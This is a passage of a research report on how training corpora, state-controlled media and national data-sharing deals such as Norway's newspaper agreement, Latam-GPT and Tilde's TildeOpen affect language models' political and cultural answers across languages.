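These results concern the form of the text more than its origin. Masoud and colleagues did not compare, for example, Egyptian newspapers with Moroccan ones, or government text with independent text on the same subjects. They also fine-tuned models that had already been through post-training, whereas a donated archive would normally be added earlier in training.

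### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team varied. Waight and colleagues changed the raw text while keeping the post-training data the same, and found that raw text matters. Bhatia and colleagues found that post-training matters by changing the post-training data and leaving the pretrained models alone. Both findings can be right, and neither experiment shows which influence is stronger.

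The choice of post-training data may also have made the effect of state news easier to detect. Waight and colleagues used a filtered version of Alpaca, which consists mainly of ordinary tasks. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, Alpaca generally changed models' positions less than WildChat did. Post-training on conversations full of cautious, neutral answers might have hidden more of the difference between scripted and unscripted news. Commercial post-training is far more extensive than training on either dataset, and developers often design it to make a model even-handed about politics.

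In two experiments, post-training in the same language as the added text reduced that text's effect, on opinions in one case and on skills in the other. When Waight and colleagues translated their post-training instructions into Chinese, the state news still affected Chinese answers, but less strongly. In Mímir, the extended model's advantage over the base model fell from 6.7% to 2.9% after both had trained on the Norwegian instructions. For the versions that started from Mistral, it fell to 0.1%. A partner country that wants its newspapers to have a lasting effect may therefore also need a say in post-training.

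The topics differ too. The Chinese government's scripts supply set phrases about the same leaders and institutions that the questions covered, while a general newspaper archive has no single position on abortion or immigration for a model to repeat. The result of almost 80% is therefore not a forecast of how far Norwegian or Estonian newspapers would move a model on such questions.

None of these experiments measured a model's values before and after adding text obtained under a deal. Mímir came closest, since it used publishers' text with their consent and trained otherwise similar models with and without it. Its team could put World Values Survey questions to the existing models, in many wordings to reduce noise, and compare the answers with those of Norwegians. The team would also need a control like the unscripted Chinese news, perhaps a model trained on an equal amount of additional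 Norwegian web text, to separate the effect of the newspapers from the effect of more Norwegian text in general. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because the team has not released the models trained on the publishers' text.

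## Tests of deployed models across languages and countries

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments in the previous section on commercial chatbots, because the training corpora are secret. They can only prompt the finished model and infer from its answers what it was trained on. Four of the six studies by Waight and colleagues use this method. The published results cover OpenAI and Anthropic models that the companies have since largely retired, so the team has rerun three of the four studies on models from 2026.

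### Phrases completed from memory

A model that was trained on the same sentence many times can often complete it. Waight and colleagues used this to look for Chinese state-coordinated media in training data they couldn't see. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of the Chinese web, and 1,000 that were typical of the rest. They gave five models the first half of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's ending was nearly identical to the real one. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary web phrases. The state phrases were also harder to predict by a standard measure, so the models were probably not just completing stock expressions.

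Newer models complete far more of these phrases, according to Messing, a co-author who built the website for the reruns. Part of the rise may come from changes in the test that make matches more likely. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on that site, explains that the 2026 models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and that the team now accepts a match anywhere in the output instead of only at the start. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within each model avoids this problem, and the models still complete the state phrases at least as often.

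Phrase completion would be a poor test of whether a developer has trained on a particular newspaper archive, for most archives. Models mainly memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data. Chinese websites had copied the official phrases many times, but a local paper's report on a 1987 council meeting may appear only once. Even when a model does complete a phrase, nobody can tell which site the developer got it from.

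### The same question in Chinese and English

If a model draws most heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state-coordinated media should affect its Chinese answers more than its English ones. In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages about political leaders, institutions and systems. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants, who did not know the original languages, chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, the latter no different from chance.

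The team then used language models as judges to cover more questions and models. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for its larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for its GPT-4o. With several models, the Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not clearly more or less favourable to the United Kingdom and the United States. This pattern counts against the idea that models are simply more polite in Chinese. It fits the influence of official news, which portrays Russia as a friend, though ordinary Chinese writers may hold the same view.

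Questions written by researchers can be artificial, so the fifth study used 822 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The team also sampled ChatGPT requests that brought up politics in Chinese. Half were for writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% were for information or opinions. Some of the slant may therefore reach people who read these texts but have never used a chatbot.

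*Model Audit* reports the same result for current models. All nine of the 2026 models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. They described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase.

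A test that only compares languages would therefore make the most slanted model look like one of the fairest. *Cross-Model Audit* corrects for this by also comparing different models' answers in the same language. It combines all the comparisons into a single scale, as chess ratings combine the results of many games. On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the answer more favourable to China.

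Unlike the original study, the reruns leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions, so their results cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

Chatbots' answers also differ between languages on matters of fact. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, five of them about Taiwan, that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin than in English.

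### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the sixth study covers 37 other countries. In each, at least 70% of the national language's speakers worldwide live in the country, so its own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

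The answer in the national language was more often the more favourable one when a country's press was less free. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 for the 2026 models across the 37 countries and China. Turkmenistan and Vietnam are at one end of this pattern, and countries such as Norway, Estonia and Iceland are at the other. For the latter group, the published results show little difference between the languages, or slightly more critical answers in the national one.

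The pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so the models are not simply more positive about everything in Turkmen. The pattern remained when they compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, so hostile English-language coverage of these countries is unlikely to be the whole cause.

But the study can't distinguish between two explanations. Censorship and official news may have filled the corpus with praise for the government, or people in these countries may sincerely think better of their governments than foreigners do and say so online. Censorship also changes what people dare to write, so even a complete copy of the corpus might not show which explanation is right. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best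 explains the results of all six. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they add that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

Several of the countries whose governments have made data-sharing deals are at the free end of this ranking. A large archive of Norwegian or Estonian newspapers would probably not make a model more flattering about that country's government, and might make it slightly less so. Deals with countries like Vietnam are more worrying because the archive would come from a state-controlled press.

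In a smaller study, the same team looked at what models say about childhood vaccination, using 41 different vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggest that health authorities, like news sources, can influence a model's answers, especially in languages that few people outside the country speak. A deal for a ministry's public-health leaflets could therefore help influence what models say about health, even if it changed no political answers.

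### Advice about family, work and religion

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to marry the person one's family has chosen, or whether an eldest child should take a job abroad when the parents need care. The prompts represented users from ten countries in seven languages by the paper's count, though its table of countries lists nine languages. Two other language models scored each of the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then converted World Values Survey results to the same scale and subtracted them from the scores.

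On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey results. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was widest on marriage and women's careers, and slightly reversed on whether to challenge a manager, where the advice was more cautious than the survey would predict. Nigeria had the largest gap of any country, at 1.85. Japan had the only negative gap, at −0.43, meaning the advice was more collectivist than the Japanese public.

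The direction of the average is plausible, but the numbers for individual countries are questionable. In the paper's table, Japan scores 5.00 on the survey questions behind four of the ten dilemmas. Because no response can score above 5, no advice on those four could count as more individualist than the Japanese public. Nigeria scores 1.00 or 1.09 on the same four, so almost any advice counts as more individualist than the Nigerian public. According to the paper, these values are national averages at the end of the survey's answer scale, but that would require practically everyone in the country to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the conversion stretched the differences between countries. Some survey question numbers also appear not to match their listed topics.

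The paper names Nigeria and India as the countries where the models' advice is furthest from survey values, with a gap of 0.82 for India. But its own tables of scores and survey values give gaps of about 1.2 for Russia and China. Because the Nigerian prompts were in English, a third of them contained no sign that the user was Nigerian, and the models could hardly have adapted their advice to Nigeria in those cases. Excluding those prompts lowers Nigeria's gap only to about 1.7, which is still the largest.

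The comparison between languages is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the survey values. It presents each dilemma in both English and the national language, always stating the user's country. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the national language, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no statistically significant difference. These shifts are small, and the prompts were machine-translated. But all three companies presumably train on a lot of Hindi, Russian and Japanese text, and if that text alone determined the advice, Claude and Gemini should have shifted in the same direction.

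### American and Chinese models

Another way to look for the influence of a corpus is to compare models from different countries, assuming that Chinese developers train on more Chinese text. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, collected 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country. They had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports, stories and other texts about these issues, then classified the stance of each text. The table shows the results for the issues about China, combining mild and strong stances.

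| Model | English: positive | English: negative | Chinese: positive | Chinese: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11.2% | 33.4% | 31.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 11.9% | 39.7% | 22.0% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16.1% | 34.1% | 38.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 12.8% | 27.1% | 39.0% | 10.8% |

In English, DeepSeek-V3 wrote negatively about these issues twice as often as positively, much like GPT-4o-mini. In Chinese, both models did the reverse. Lim and Röttger measured how much the mix of stances changed with the language and with the developer's country, using a statistic that is 0 when two mixes are identical. Overall, language had a larger effect (0.066) than the developer's country (0.056), but the country usually mattered more on issues concerning the United States. A company's location alone would therefore be a poor guide to what its model writes about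 China in English.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, tested models' social values using 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, such as "Organ donation should be mandatory". They worked out what agreeing with each statement would imply on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, then asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed. The American pair differed from the Chinese pair in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people on all six dimensions.

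That result comes only from statements on which the two pairs disagreed, so it overstates the contrast. When all the relevant statements are included, DeepSeek no longer fits the Chinese pattern. China scores high on hierarchy and low on indulgence, but DeepSeek's answers were about as opposed to hierarchy as those of the American models and were the most indulgent of the four. Qwen still matched the Chinese pattern. There were only two models from each country, so DeepSeek makes up half the Chinese sample.

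*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek using Hofstede's own questionnaire. It measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences on the six dimensions, and counted a total of 90 or less as a close match. When asked in English, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 from the United States. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both stayed closer to the United States than to China even when the researchers asked in Chinese and told the model to answer as a Chinese person. GPT-4.1, an American model, produced the only close match with China, when asked in Chinese.

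DeepSeek's V4 Pro repeats official phrases about China's political system, while earlier DeepSeek versions answer questions about ordinary life more like Americans do. The versions and tests differ, so the contrast isn't exact, but it shows that a single measure of "Chineseness" could be badly misleading. A model can express a government's views without reflecting the values of that country's people, and a test about leaders and institutions can't show whether it reflects those values.

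Home bias also appears across models. Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom worldwide with a human benchmark. The models generally rated countries more harshly than the benchmark did, but five of the six rated their home country more favorably than that pattern would predict, in some cases by a factor of more than three.

### Why answers don't reveal the corpus

Negru and colleagues think the values these models express are more likely to come from post-training than from a company training its model on its own country's text. They consider it unlikely that developers manipulated corpora of that size on purpose. But corpora can differ without manipulation, for example if a Chinese company collects more Chinese pages. Post-training is still a serious alternative explanation, because the experiments in the previous section show that it can change a model's opinions, and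 no outsider can see how much of it a company did in each language.

The lack of a gap between a model's Chinese and English answers also doesn't show that its training data is free of state text. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the gap by fine-tuning the model heavily or by having it translate every question behind the scenes. The state's text would still be in the corpus, and its influence might then reach every language equally.

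Translation can also create differences between languages. Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate for prompts, as did Negru and colleagues, and no Chinese speaker checked the Chinese versions in the debate study. A word for "duty" that sounds weightier in Hindi than in English could change a model's advice without any difference in what the model learned about Indian families. Lim and Röttger translated their prompts by hand and checked that the meanings matched, so translation is a less likely explanation for the large differences they found between languages.

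Many chatbots also search the web while answering. The American think tank FDD (2026) observes that they often send users to free state media instead of paywalled Western newspapers. A chatbot could repeat a Chinese claim about Taiwan because it just found the claim in a search. This may partly explain NewsGuard's results, since the products NewsGuard tested include Perplexity's answer engine, which searches the web.

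Scores also depend on what the prompt says about the user. In Jeripity Venkata's data, adding "I am from Mexico" to the Spanish prompts lowered the average score from 4.05 to 3.52, a bigger change than any of the three models showed between languages. The training corpus was the same with and without that sentence.

The kind of document a model is writing can change the values it expresses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Llama 3.3's choices were significantly different in 37% of comparisons when the task changed, 10% when the instructions were reworded, and 5% when the randomness setting changed. Compared with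 their averages, all five models were more favourable to poorer countries, mostly in the southern hemisphere and Asia, when writing video scripts and less favourable when they had no task.

Most of the tests in this section ask a question with no surrounding task. This evidence suggests that this is one setting among many, and possibly an unusual one. An audit might find that a model's answers about religion match Estonians' views, but the same model's help with a teenager's school essay could reflect quite different views.

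The audits can show that a model's answers tilt in a particular direction under stated conditions, and Waight and colleagues found that some tilts recur across companies and model generations. None of the audits can show that a data-sharing deal caused a tilt, because they compare languages, countries or companies at one point in time, and a deal is only one of many differences between them.

### Testing a model before and after a deal

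A better test would follow the same family of models over time. Suppose a developer signs a dated agreement for a country's newspapers. Researchers could put the same questions to the last version trained before the newspapers arrived and the first version trained after, and measure how far each is from the survey answers of the partner population. Since new versions change in many other ways, they would do the same for similar countries that signed nothing. The estimate is then

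effect of the deal = (P_after − P_before) − (C_after − C_before)

where P is the model's average distance from the partner population and C its average distance from the populations of the control countries. If P falls from 30 points to 24 and C from 30 to 26, the model has moved 6 points closer to the partner population, but 4 of those points probably come from general changes. The deal may account for the other 2.

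The method depends on the partner and the controls being on similar paths before the deal, so researchers would need several earlier versions to check. For Estonia, Lithuania would be a reasonable control. Finland would be riskier, because Finnish is related to Estonian and might benefit from the Estonian text, which would make the deal's effect look smaller than it was. Waight and colleagues saw a similar spillover from Chinese to Japanese in their training experiment. Models from a second developer without access to the newspapers would provide another check, since they should show no comparable shift. That check would not work for the Estonian collection, because the institute offers it to everyone on the same terms.

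Researchers need to know when the text entered training, but companies rarely disclose that date, and it could be a year after the deal is signed. Old model versions also become unavailable. Good Authority's article describes the models in the published paper as essentially retired by the time the paper came out. Researchers would therefore have to record the earlier version's answers as soon as a government announced a deal, before they knew whether it would be carried out.

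The test would also need to stay constant. The reruns by Waight and colleagues are good evidence that the language gap persists, but they can't reliably show whether it has grown, because the team changed the judges and the treatment of refusals along with the models. A before-and-after test should use the same judges for every model version, several wordings of each question, and several tasks, such as writing an essay, giving advice, and answering the survey question alone.

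A test can distinguish a population's views from its government's only on questions where the two differ. Researchers should therefore include issues on which surveys show that most people reject the official position, and compare each answer with both the official position and the majority view. If training on a state publisher's archive moved a model's answers to those questions toward the official position and away from the majority view, the deal would have failed the population whose data it covered.

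## Corpora built by negotiation: Norway, Latin America, Latvia and Ukraine, Iceland

A before-and-after test needs a dated agreement and a developer that reports what it trained on. Norway comes closest to providing both, because the National Library's agreement with the newspapers and a count of the words used to train the resulting model are public.

### The Norwegian newspaper agreement

The National Library of Norway signed the *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* on 19 December 2025 with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor signed for 23 associations, including those of translators, composers and photographers, but the library may train models only on newspaper text that is at least a year old. The agreement excludes books, magazines, weeklies, the specialised press and all images.

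The National Library of Norway's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) reports that the government had asked the library to seek agreements with rightsholders so that it could publish models lawfully. In Mímir, newspapers alone had produced almost all of the gain in test scores, so the library may well have secured the most useful text.

It pays NOK 45 million a year (more than $4 million), adjusted for inflation. This is a little over a hundredth of a krone a year for each of the 3.5 billion words of newspaper text in its current corpus. Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere* reports that Kopinor included the first payment in its September 2026 payout to rightsholders. Some journalists could receive up to NOK 10,000 each, according to *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026).

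Publishers can withdraw their works at any time, but only from future training. They can also list individual articles for removal, for example because of defamation or privacy. Every three months, the library must delete the listed articles from the corpus. Models the library has already trained and released stay in circulation, even if the agreement ends.

The library may share its models but not the corpus. A company that wants the newspapers must first get permission from the rightsholders, and the library will then help deliver the text. The Norwegian agreement does not give Meta or OpenAI access to the articles, so any tilt toward Norwegians would be limited to the library's models and whatever others build from them. Estonia's language institute, in contrast, offers its collection to every developer on the same terms.

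If too many publishers withdraw, the library can renegotiate or terminate the agreement immediately. It made the deal on the condition that the remaining text is "representative in terms of volume, language, genre, and time period". The agreement doesn't define how to measure this, and none of the four criteria covers who wrote the text. A corpus could meet them and still contain very little written by immigrants, or by anyone who isn't a journalist.

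Another clause limits the agreement to the library's own training, so it doesn't cover any pretraining that a base model has already had. This is in tension with the preamble, which accuses global technology companies of building AI largely on "unlawful use of copyrighted works", because the library's Borealis models are built on Gemma, Google's family of open models. *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026) reports that Wilfred Østgulen, the library's IT director, said at the August 2026 launch that the library had to work this way to have a chance. Nygård-Hansen welcomes the payment to newspapers but argues that Norway can't yet call the result digital sovereignty.

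### What went into Borealis

The library released the first Borealis models in May 2026, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They use very little of the newspapers, only about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and opening paragraphs, which the library added to the post-training data. It also released "open" versions without those exercises. The National Library of Norway (2026) reports that the full versions scored slightly higher on some measures, but it expects larger differences only after pretraining on the newspapers.

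Borealis 2 did use them for pretraining. The model card *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, from the library's AI laboratory (NbAiLab), describes a preview version with 26 billion parameters. The laboratory took a version of Gemma 4 that Google had already post-trained, continued pretraining it on a corpus called Aurora, and then post-trained it again on the laboratory's own instructions. The table shows how much text Aurora contains in selected languages, before and after the laboratory repeated some of it to give it more weight.

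| Language | Words before repetition (millions) | Words after repetition (millions) | Share after repetition | Words from licensed newspapers, before repetition (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Bokmål | 24,311 | 24,311 | 51.1% | 3,223 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1,112 | 11,121 | 23.4% | 318 |
| Danish | 4,636 | 4,636 | 9.7% | 0.04 |
| Faroese | 153 | 1,534 | 3.2% | none |
| Icelandic | 618 | 618 | 1.3% | 0.0005 |
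| Six Sámi languages | 50 | 219 | 0.5% | 0.08 |
| All languages in Aurora | 35,903 | 47,589 | 100% | 3,541 |

The newspapers make up 9.9% of the corpus before repetition and 13.5% after it. These figures are far better evidence of inclusion than anything in the government memoranda. Much of the increase comes from Nynorsk text, which the laboratory repeated ten times. This raised Nynorsk's share from 9% of the licensed newspaper text to half of the newspaper text used in training.

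Such heavy repetition makes a model more likely to memorise text. Tilde, a Latvian company, limited repetition to 2.5 times in its own model because the risk rises when a model sees text more than three or four times. Borealis 2 might therefore reproduce passages from Nynorsk newspapers more readily than from Bokmål ones, and publishers would not want that.

The newspapers are a tiny share of the model's training data. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens, according to NbAiLab's *borealis-1b*. If Gemma 4 was trained on a similar amount, the newspapers, at 1.4 tokens per word, make up about 0.06% of it. They were added late in training, when text tends to have more influence, but most of what the model learned about marriage, religion or politics probably still comes from text that Norwegian publishers did not negotiate over.

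### The missing Sámi newspapers

The agreement's stated aim is to build models based on "Norwegian and Sámi language, history, and culture", yet the licensed newspapers contain about 82,000 words in Sámi languages, or one word in 43,000. A daily paper of 50,000 words would print that much in two days, so no Sámi-language newspaper can have contributed more than a small number of articles.

The rest of the 50 million Sámi words come mainly from web collections and GiellaLT, a language-technology project for Sámi and other northern languages. Even the websites of Norwegian state institutions have far more Sámi than the newspapers do. The National Library of Norway's *maalfrid 2026* (2026) counts 3.1 million tokens in Northern, Southern and Lule Sámi on those sites.

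The laboratory could have given Sámi more weight. It repeated Faroese and the five smaller Sámi languages ten times, but repeated Northern Sámi, the largest Sámi language, only about three times. Repeating Northern Sámi ten times too would have raised the Sámi share from about 0.5% to 1.1%. It is hard to know without a test whether that would have produced better Sámi or just more memorised sentences.

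The government's commission to the library covers Bokmål, Nynorsk and the Sámi languages, but Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* describes the August models as models for Bokmål and Nynorsk. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026), from the state-owned company that provides the computing power, mentions models for Sámi as part of the wider family. Outside the agreement, Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) built NorMistral-11B specifically for Bokmål, Nynorsk and Northern Sámi. When the library tested the first Borealis models, it found that NorMistral models were still very strong on some Sámi tasks.

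### How Borealis performs

In the library's own tests, the first Borealis models did well on Norwegian grammar, knowledge and instructions, while Gemma still did well on several general measures. The model card for Borealis 2 gives no benchmark scores and warns that the preview isn't fully safety-aligned.

Researchers at Simula had warned that part of the first Borealis models' advantage came from memorised Norwegian rules, which go out of date. In an outside test, Nicolaysen (2026, *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*) therefore compared Borealis 2 with the Gemma 4 model it started from, using questions about 503 numbers set by Norwegian laws and regulations. On the 411 questions to which both models gave an interpretable answer, Borealis 2 alone gave an outdated number 10 times and Gemma 4 alone did so 11 times, so the extra training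 had not made the problem noticeably worse.

It hadn't improved the model's knowledge of these rules either. Borealis 2 gave the correct number for 14 of the 503 questions and Gemma 4 for 23. The newspapers in Mímir also barely changed scores for world knowledge. But Nicolaysen's comparison of the two models can't isolate the effect of the newspapers, because Borealis 2 also had other new raw text and different post-training.

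These tests don't show whether Borealis's values have become more Norwegian. Simula's *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment* compared an earlier Borealis model with four others in 36 Norwegian scenarios, but its aim was to assess safety. Anyone can download Gemma 4 and Borealis 2 and compare their survey answers with Norwegians' answers, but to attribute a difference between the models to the agreement, researchers would need a version of Borealis 2 trained without the newspapers.

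The agreement requires a special licence for models trained on the newspapers. Users must not deliberately recreate the training data or offer a service that mainly replaces access to the newspapers. According to the National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026), these limits mean that the models don't count as open source under the usual definition, although businesses may use them. Users must also follow the base model's licence.

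The project's future is uncertain. In October 2026, Kopinor asked the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, in *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* how the government could abruptly halt its most important AI project for the Norwegian language. Neither side can end the agreement by ordinary notice before January 2028, so the library might have to pay for newspapers in 2027 without training a new model on them.

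### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT has many more partners than the Norwegian project, but what each one supplied is much less clear. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, Cenia, launched the model on 10 February 2026. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) reports contributions from universities, libraries, foundations, government bodies and civil society groups in countries including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The model cost $550,000 to develop, roughly an eighth of what Norway pays for newspapers each year.

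The contributions included court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025). Crawlers had missed many of these sources, so the partnerships probably provided new text. But judges and textbook writers are a small part of any country. A model could learn from these texts how Argentine courts work or what Colombian schools teach about the past without learning much about how families in either country argue over money.

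When Omar Florez, who leads the pretraining team, presented the work in NTT DATA's *Latam GPT* (2026), the project had more than 50 partner institutions. Like the Norwegians, the team began with an American model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama already trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The team planned to continue pretraining on 300 billion more, so regional text would make up at most 2% of the model's training tokens.

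The project's best-known figure is the more than eight terabytes of data it gathered. If all of that were plain text, at about four bytes per token, it would be about 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times the planned amount. The team may have discarded much of the data or kept only a sample, or many of the files may have been in bulky formats such as scanned pages. An institution that handed over a large archive therefore can't tell from the archive's size how much the model learned from it.

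Adding regional text also damaged the model's existing knowledge, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. In one of the team's runs, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 73% to 63%. The team tried to prevent this by mixing in science and mathematics text and by reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. A lower rate helps preserve the Llama model's knowledge, but presumably also any American assumptions that came with it.

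Neither the launch reports nor Florez's presentation breaks the text down by country, so it is unclear whether the corpus is dominated by the countries with the most partners, or by Chile, which leads the project. The number of partners would be a poor guide, because one national library could supply more text than 20 universities and the team decides how much weight each source gets. The presentation lists the training dataset among the things the project is making open. If the documents are labeled by source, outsiders could count tokens by country and compare them with populations.

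Such a count should separate text from the partners from text about their countries. The team also uses web pages in Spanish, Portuguese and English, and text it generates with AI. Web pages in Spanish could come from Spain, and a synthetic article about Peru might repeat how an American model already describes Peru.

The plan to include Indigenous languages is still mostly unrealized. Before the launch, Brookings described a corpus that included them and discussed the difficulties of Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun. At the launch, Dawn reported that the training text was mainly Spanish and Portuguese and that the developers intended to add Indigenous languages. Dawn's list of countries, which may be incomplete, omits Bolivia and Paraguay, where many people speak such languages. Cenia's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity would probably take at least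 a decade.

The team made two tests of its own. Choclo has 200,000 questions and answers about popular people, places and things in Latin America, generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Trueque has about 2,000 questions and answers collected over six months from Latin Americans who used the project's chat service. Trueque is more interesting because its questions came from people in the region. But those people were volunteers with internet access, and probably not typical of their countries.

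Both tests measure what a model knows about Latin America, so a high score would show local knowledge, not shared values. An independent evaluation could use surveys from several of the contributing countries to check whether Latam-GPT's answers are closer than those of the Llama model it started from to the views of Peruvians as well as Chileans. Alejandro Barros, an engineering professor at the University of Chile, said Latam-GPT had "no chance" of competing with the major models because of its tiny budget. If he is right, most Latin Americans will keep using models that weren't trained on the partners' text, unless the developers of those models train on the open dataset.

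### Latvia, Ukraine and the TildeOpen model

Odessa Journal's *Ukraine and Latvia have agreed to deepen cooperation* names four signatories to the memorandum between the two countries: Ukraine's digital ministry, its office for European integration, Latvia's National Artificial Intelligence Center and Tilde, a language-technology company. They plan to exchange expertise and develop language models together. Unlike the Norwegian agreement, the memorandum does not specify any text, and the announcement mentions no transfer of datasets.

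Ukraine's most pressing need is to translate and analyse EU law during its membership negotiations. Officials said they chose Tilde because its platform accounts for Ukrainian phrasing, word forms and style. The work could eventually produce a large body of EU law in Ukrainian, as accession did in Croatian, but these texts would have the same limits as a guide to what people think.

Tilde's existing model, TildeOpen, gives a better idea of how the company treats different languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report training it from scratch on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages, using about 1.5 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer in Finland. Most of the text came from public web collections, so the model shows what a developer can do for small languages without a data-sharing deal.

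The team began with the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Most tokenizers split a sentence in a small language into more tokens than the same sentence in English, so the small language takes more computation to process. Tilde adjusted its tokenizer until the same content took a similar number of tokens in 17 "focus" languages, including Latvian, Ukrainian and Russian.

It then repeated text in the smaller languages up to about 2.5 times. This raised Latvian from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion, close to Ukrainian, which had 26.6 billion without repetition. Russian still had 77.5 billion and English 397.4 billion. To reduce the remaining gap, the team gave the languages equal exposure in the first 7.5% of training and the last 25%, and kept closer to their natural proportions in between. The middle phase could then draw on the greater variety of text in the larger languages,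 while the last phase gave the smaller ones more weight when it probably matters most.

Professional editors marked errors in texts that the models had written. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. In Estonian, it made about half as many errors as EuroLLM. Only two editors judged each language, but their personal taste is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in Latvian.

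TildeOpen improved more in language than in knowledge. On national school exams in their original languages, it scored 66.6%, ahead of EuroLLM at 62.5% but behind Gemma 2 at 71.2%. Balancing the languages can make a model write much better Latvian without giving it the broad knowledge of a model from a richer company.

### Filtering Russian text

Tilde treated Russian differently from every other language. It first filtered by source, excluding websites in any language that were on lists of banned or unreliable sources. These included Russian state media under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. The developers regard excluding the sanctioned outlets as a legal obligation.

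The team then filtered the remaining Russian documents by topic, a step it did not apply to other languages. Software sorted the documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, and the team deleted the clusters with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian text on these subjects doesn't show what Russians would say if they could speak freely. Most of it comes from Russia, where people can be imprisoned for up to 15 years for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and where the law suppresses positive statements about LGBT people. A model trained on this text would learn views that the state enforces, including justifications for invading Ukraine, which Tilde now works with. The experiment with scripted Chinese news makes this concern reasonable.

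But deleting the text is also a value judgment. The topic filter can't distinguish the Kremlin's account of the war from a critic's. It could easily have removed articles by Meduza, an independent Russian news site based in Riga, or posts by Russian-speaking Ukrainians describing the invasion. The developers accept that they risk losing social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. A Russian speaker in Latvia who asks TildeOpen about history may therefore get an answer that the model learned mostly from other languages.

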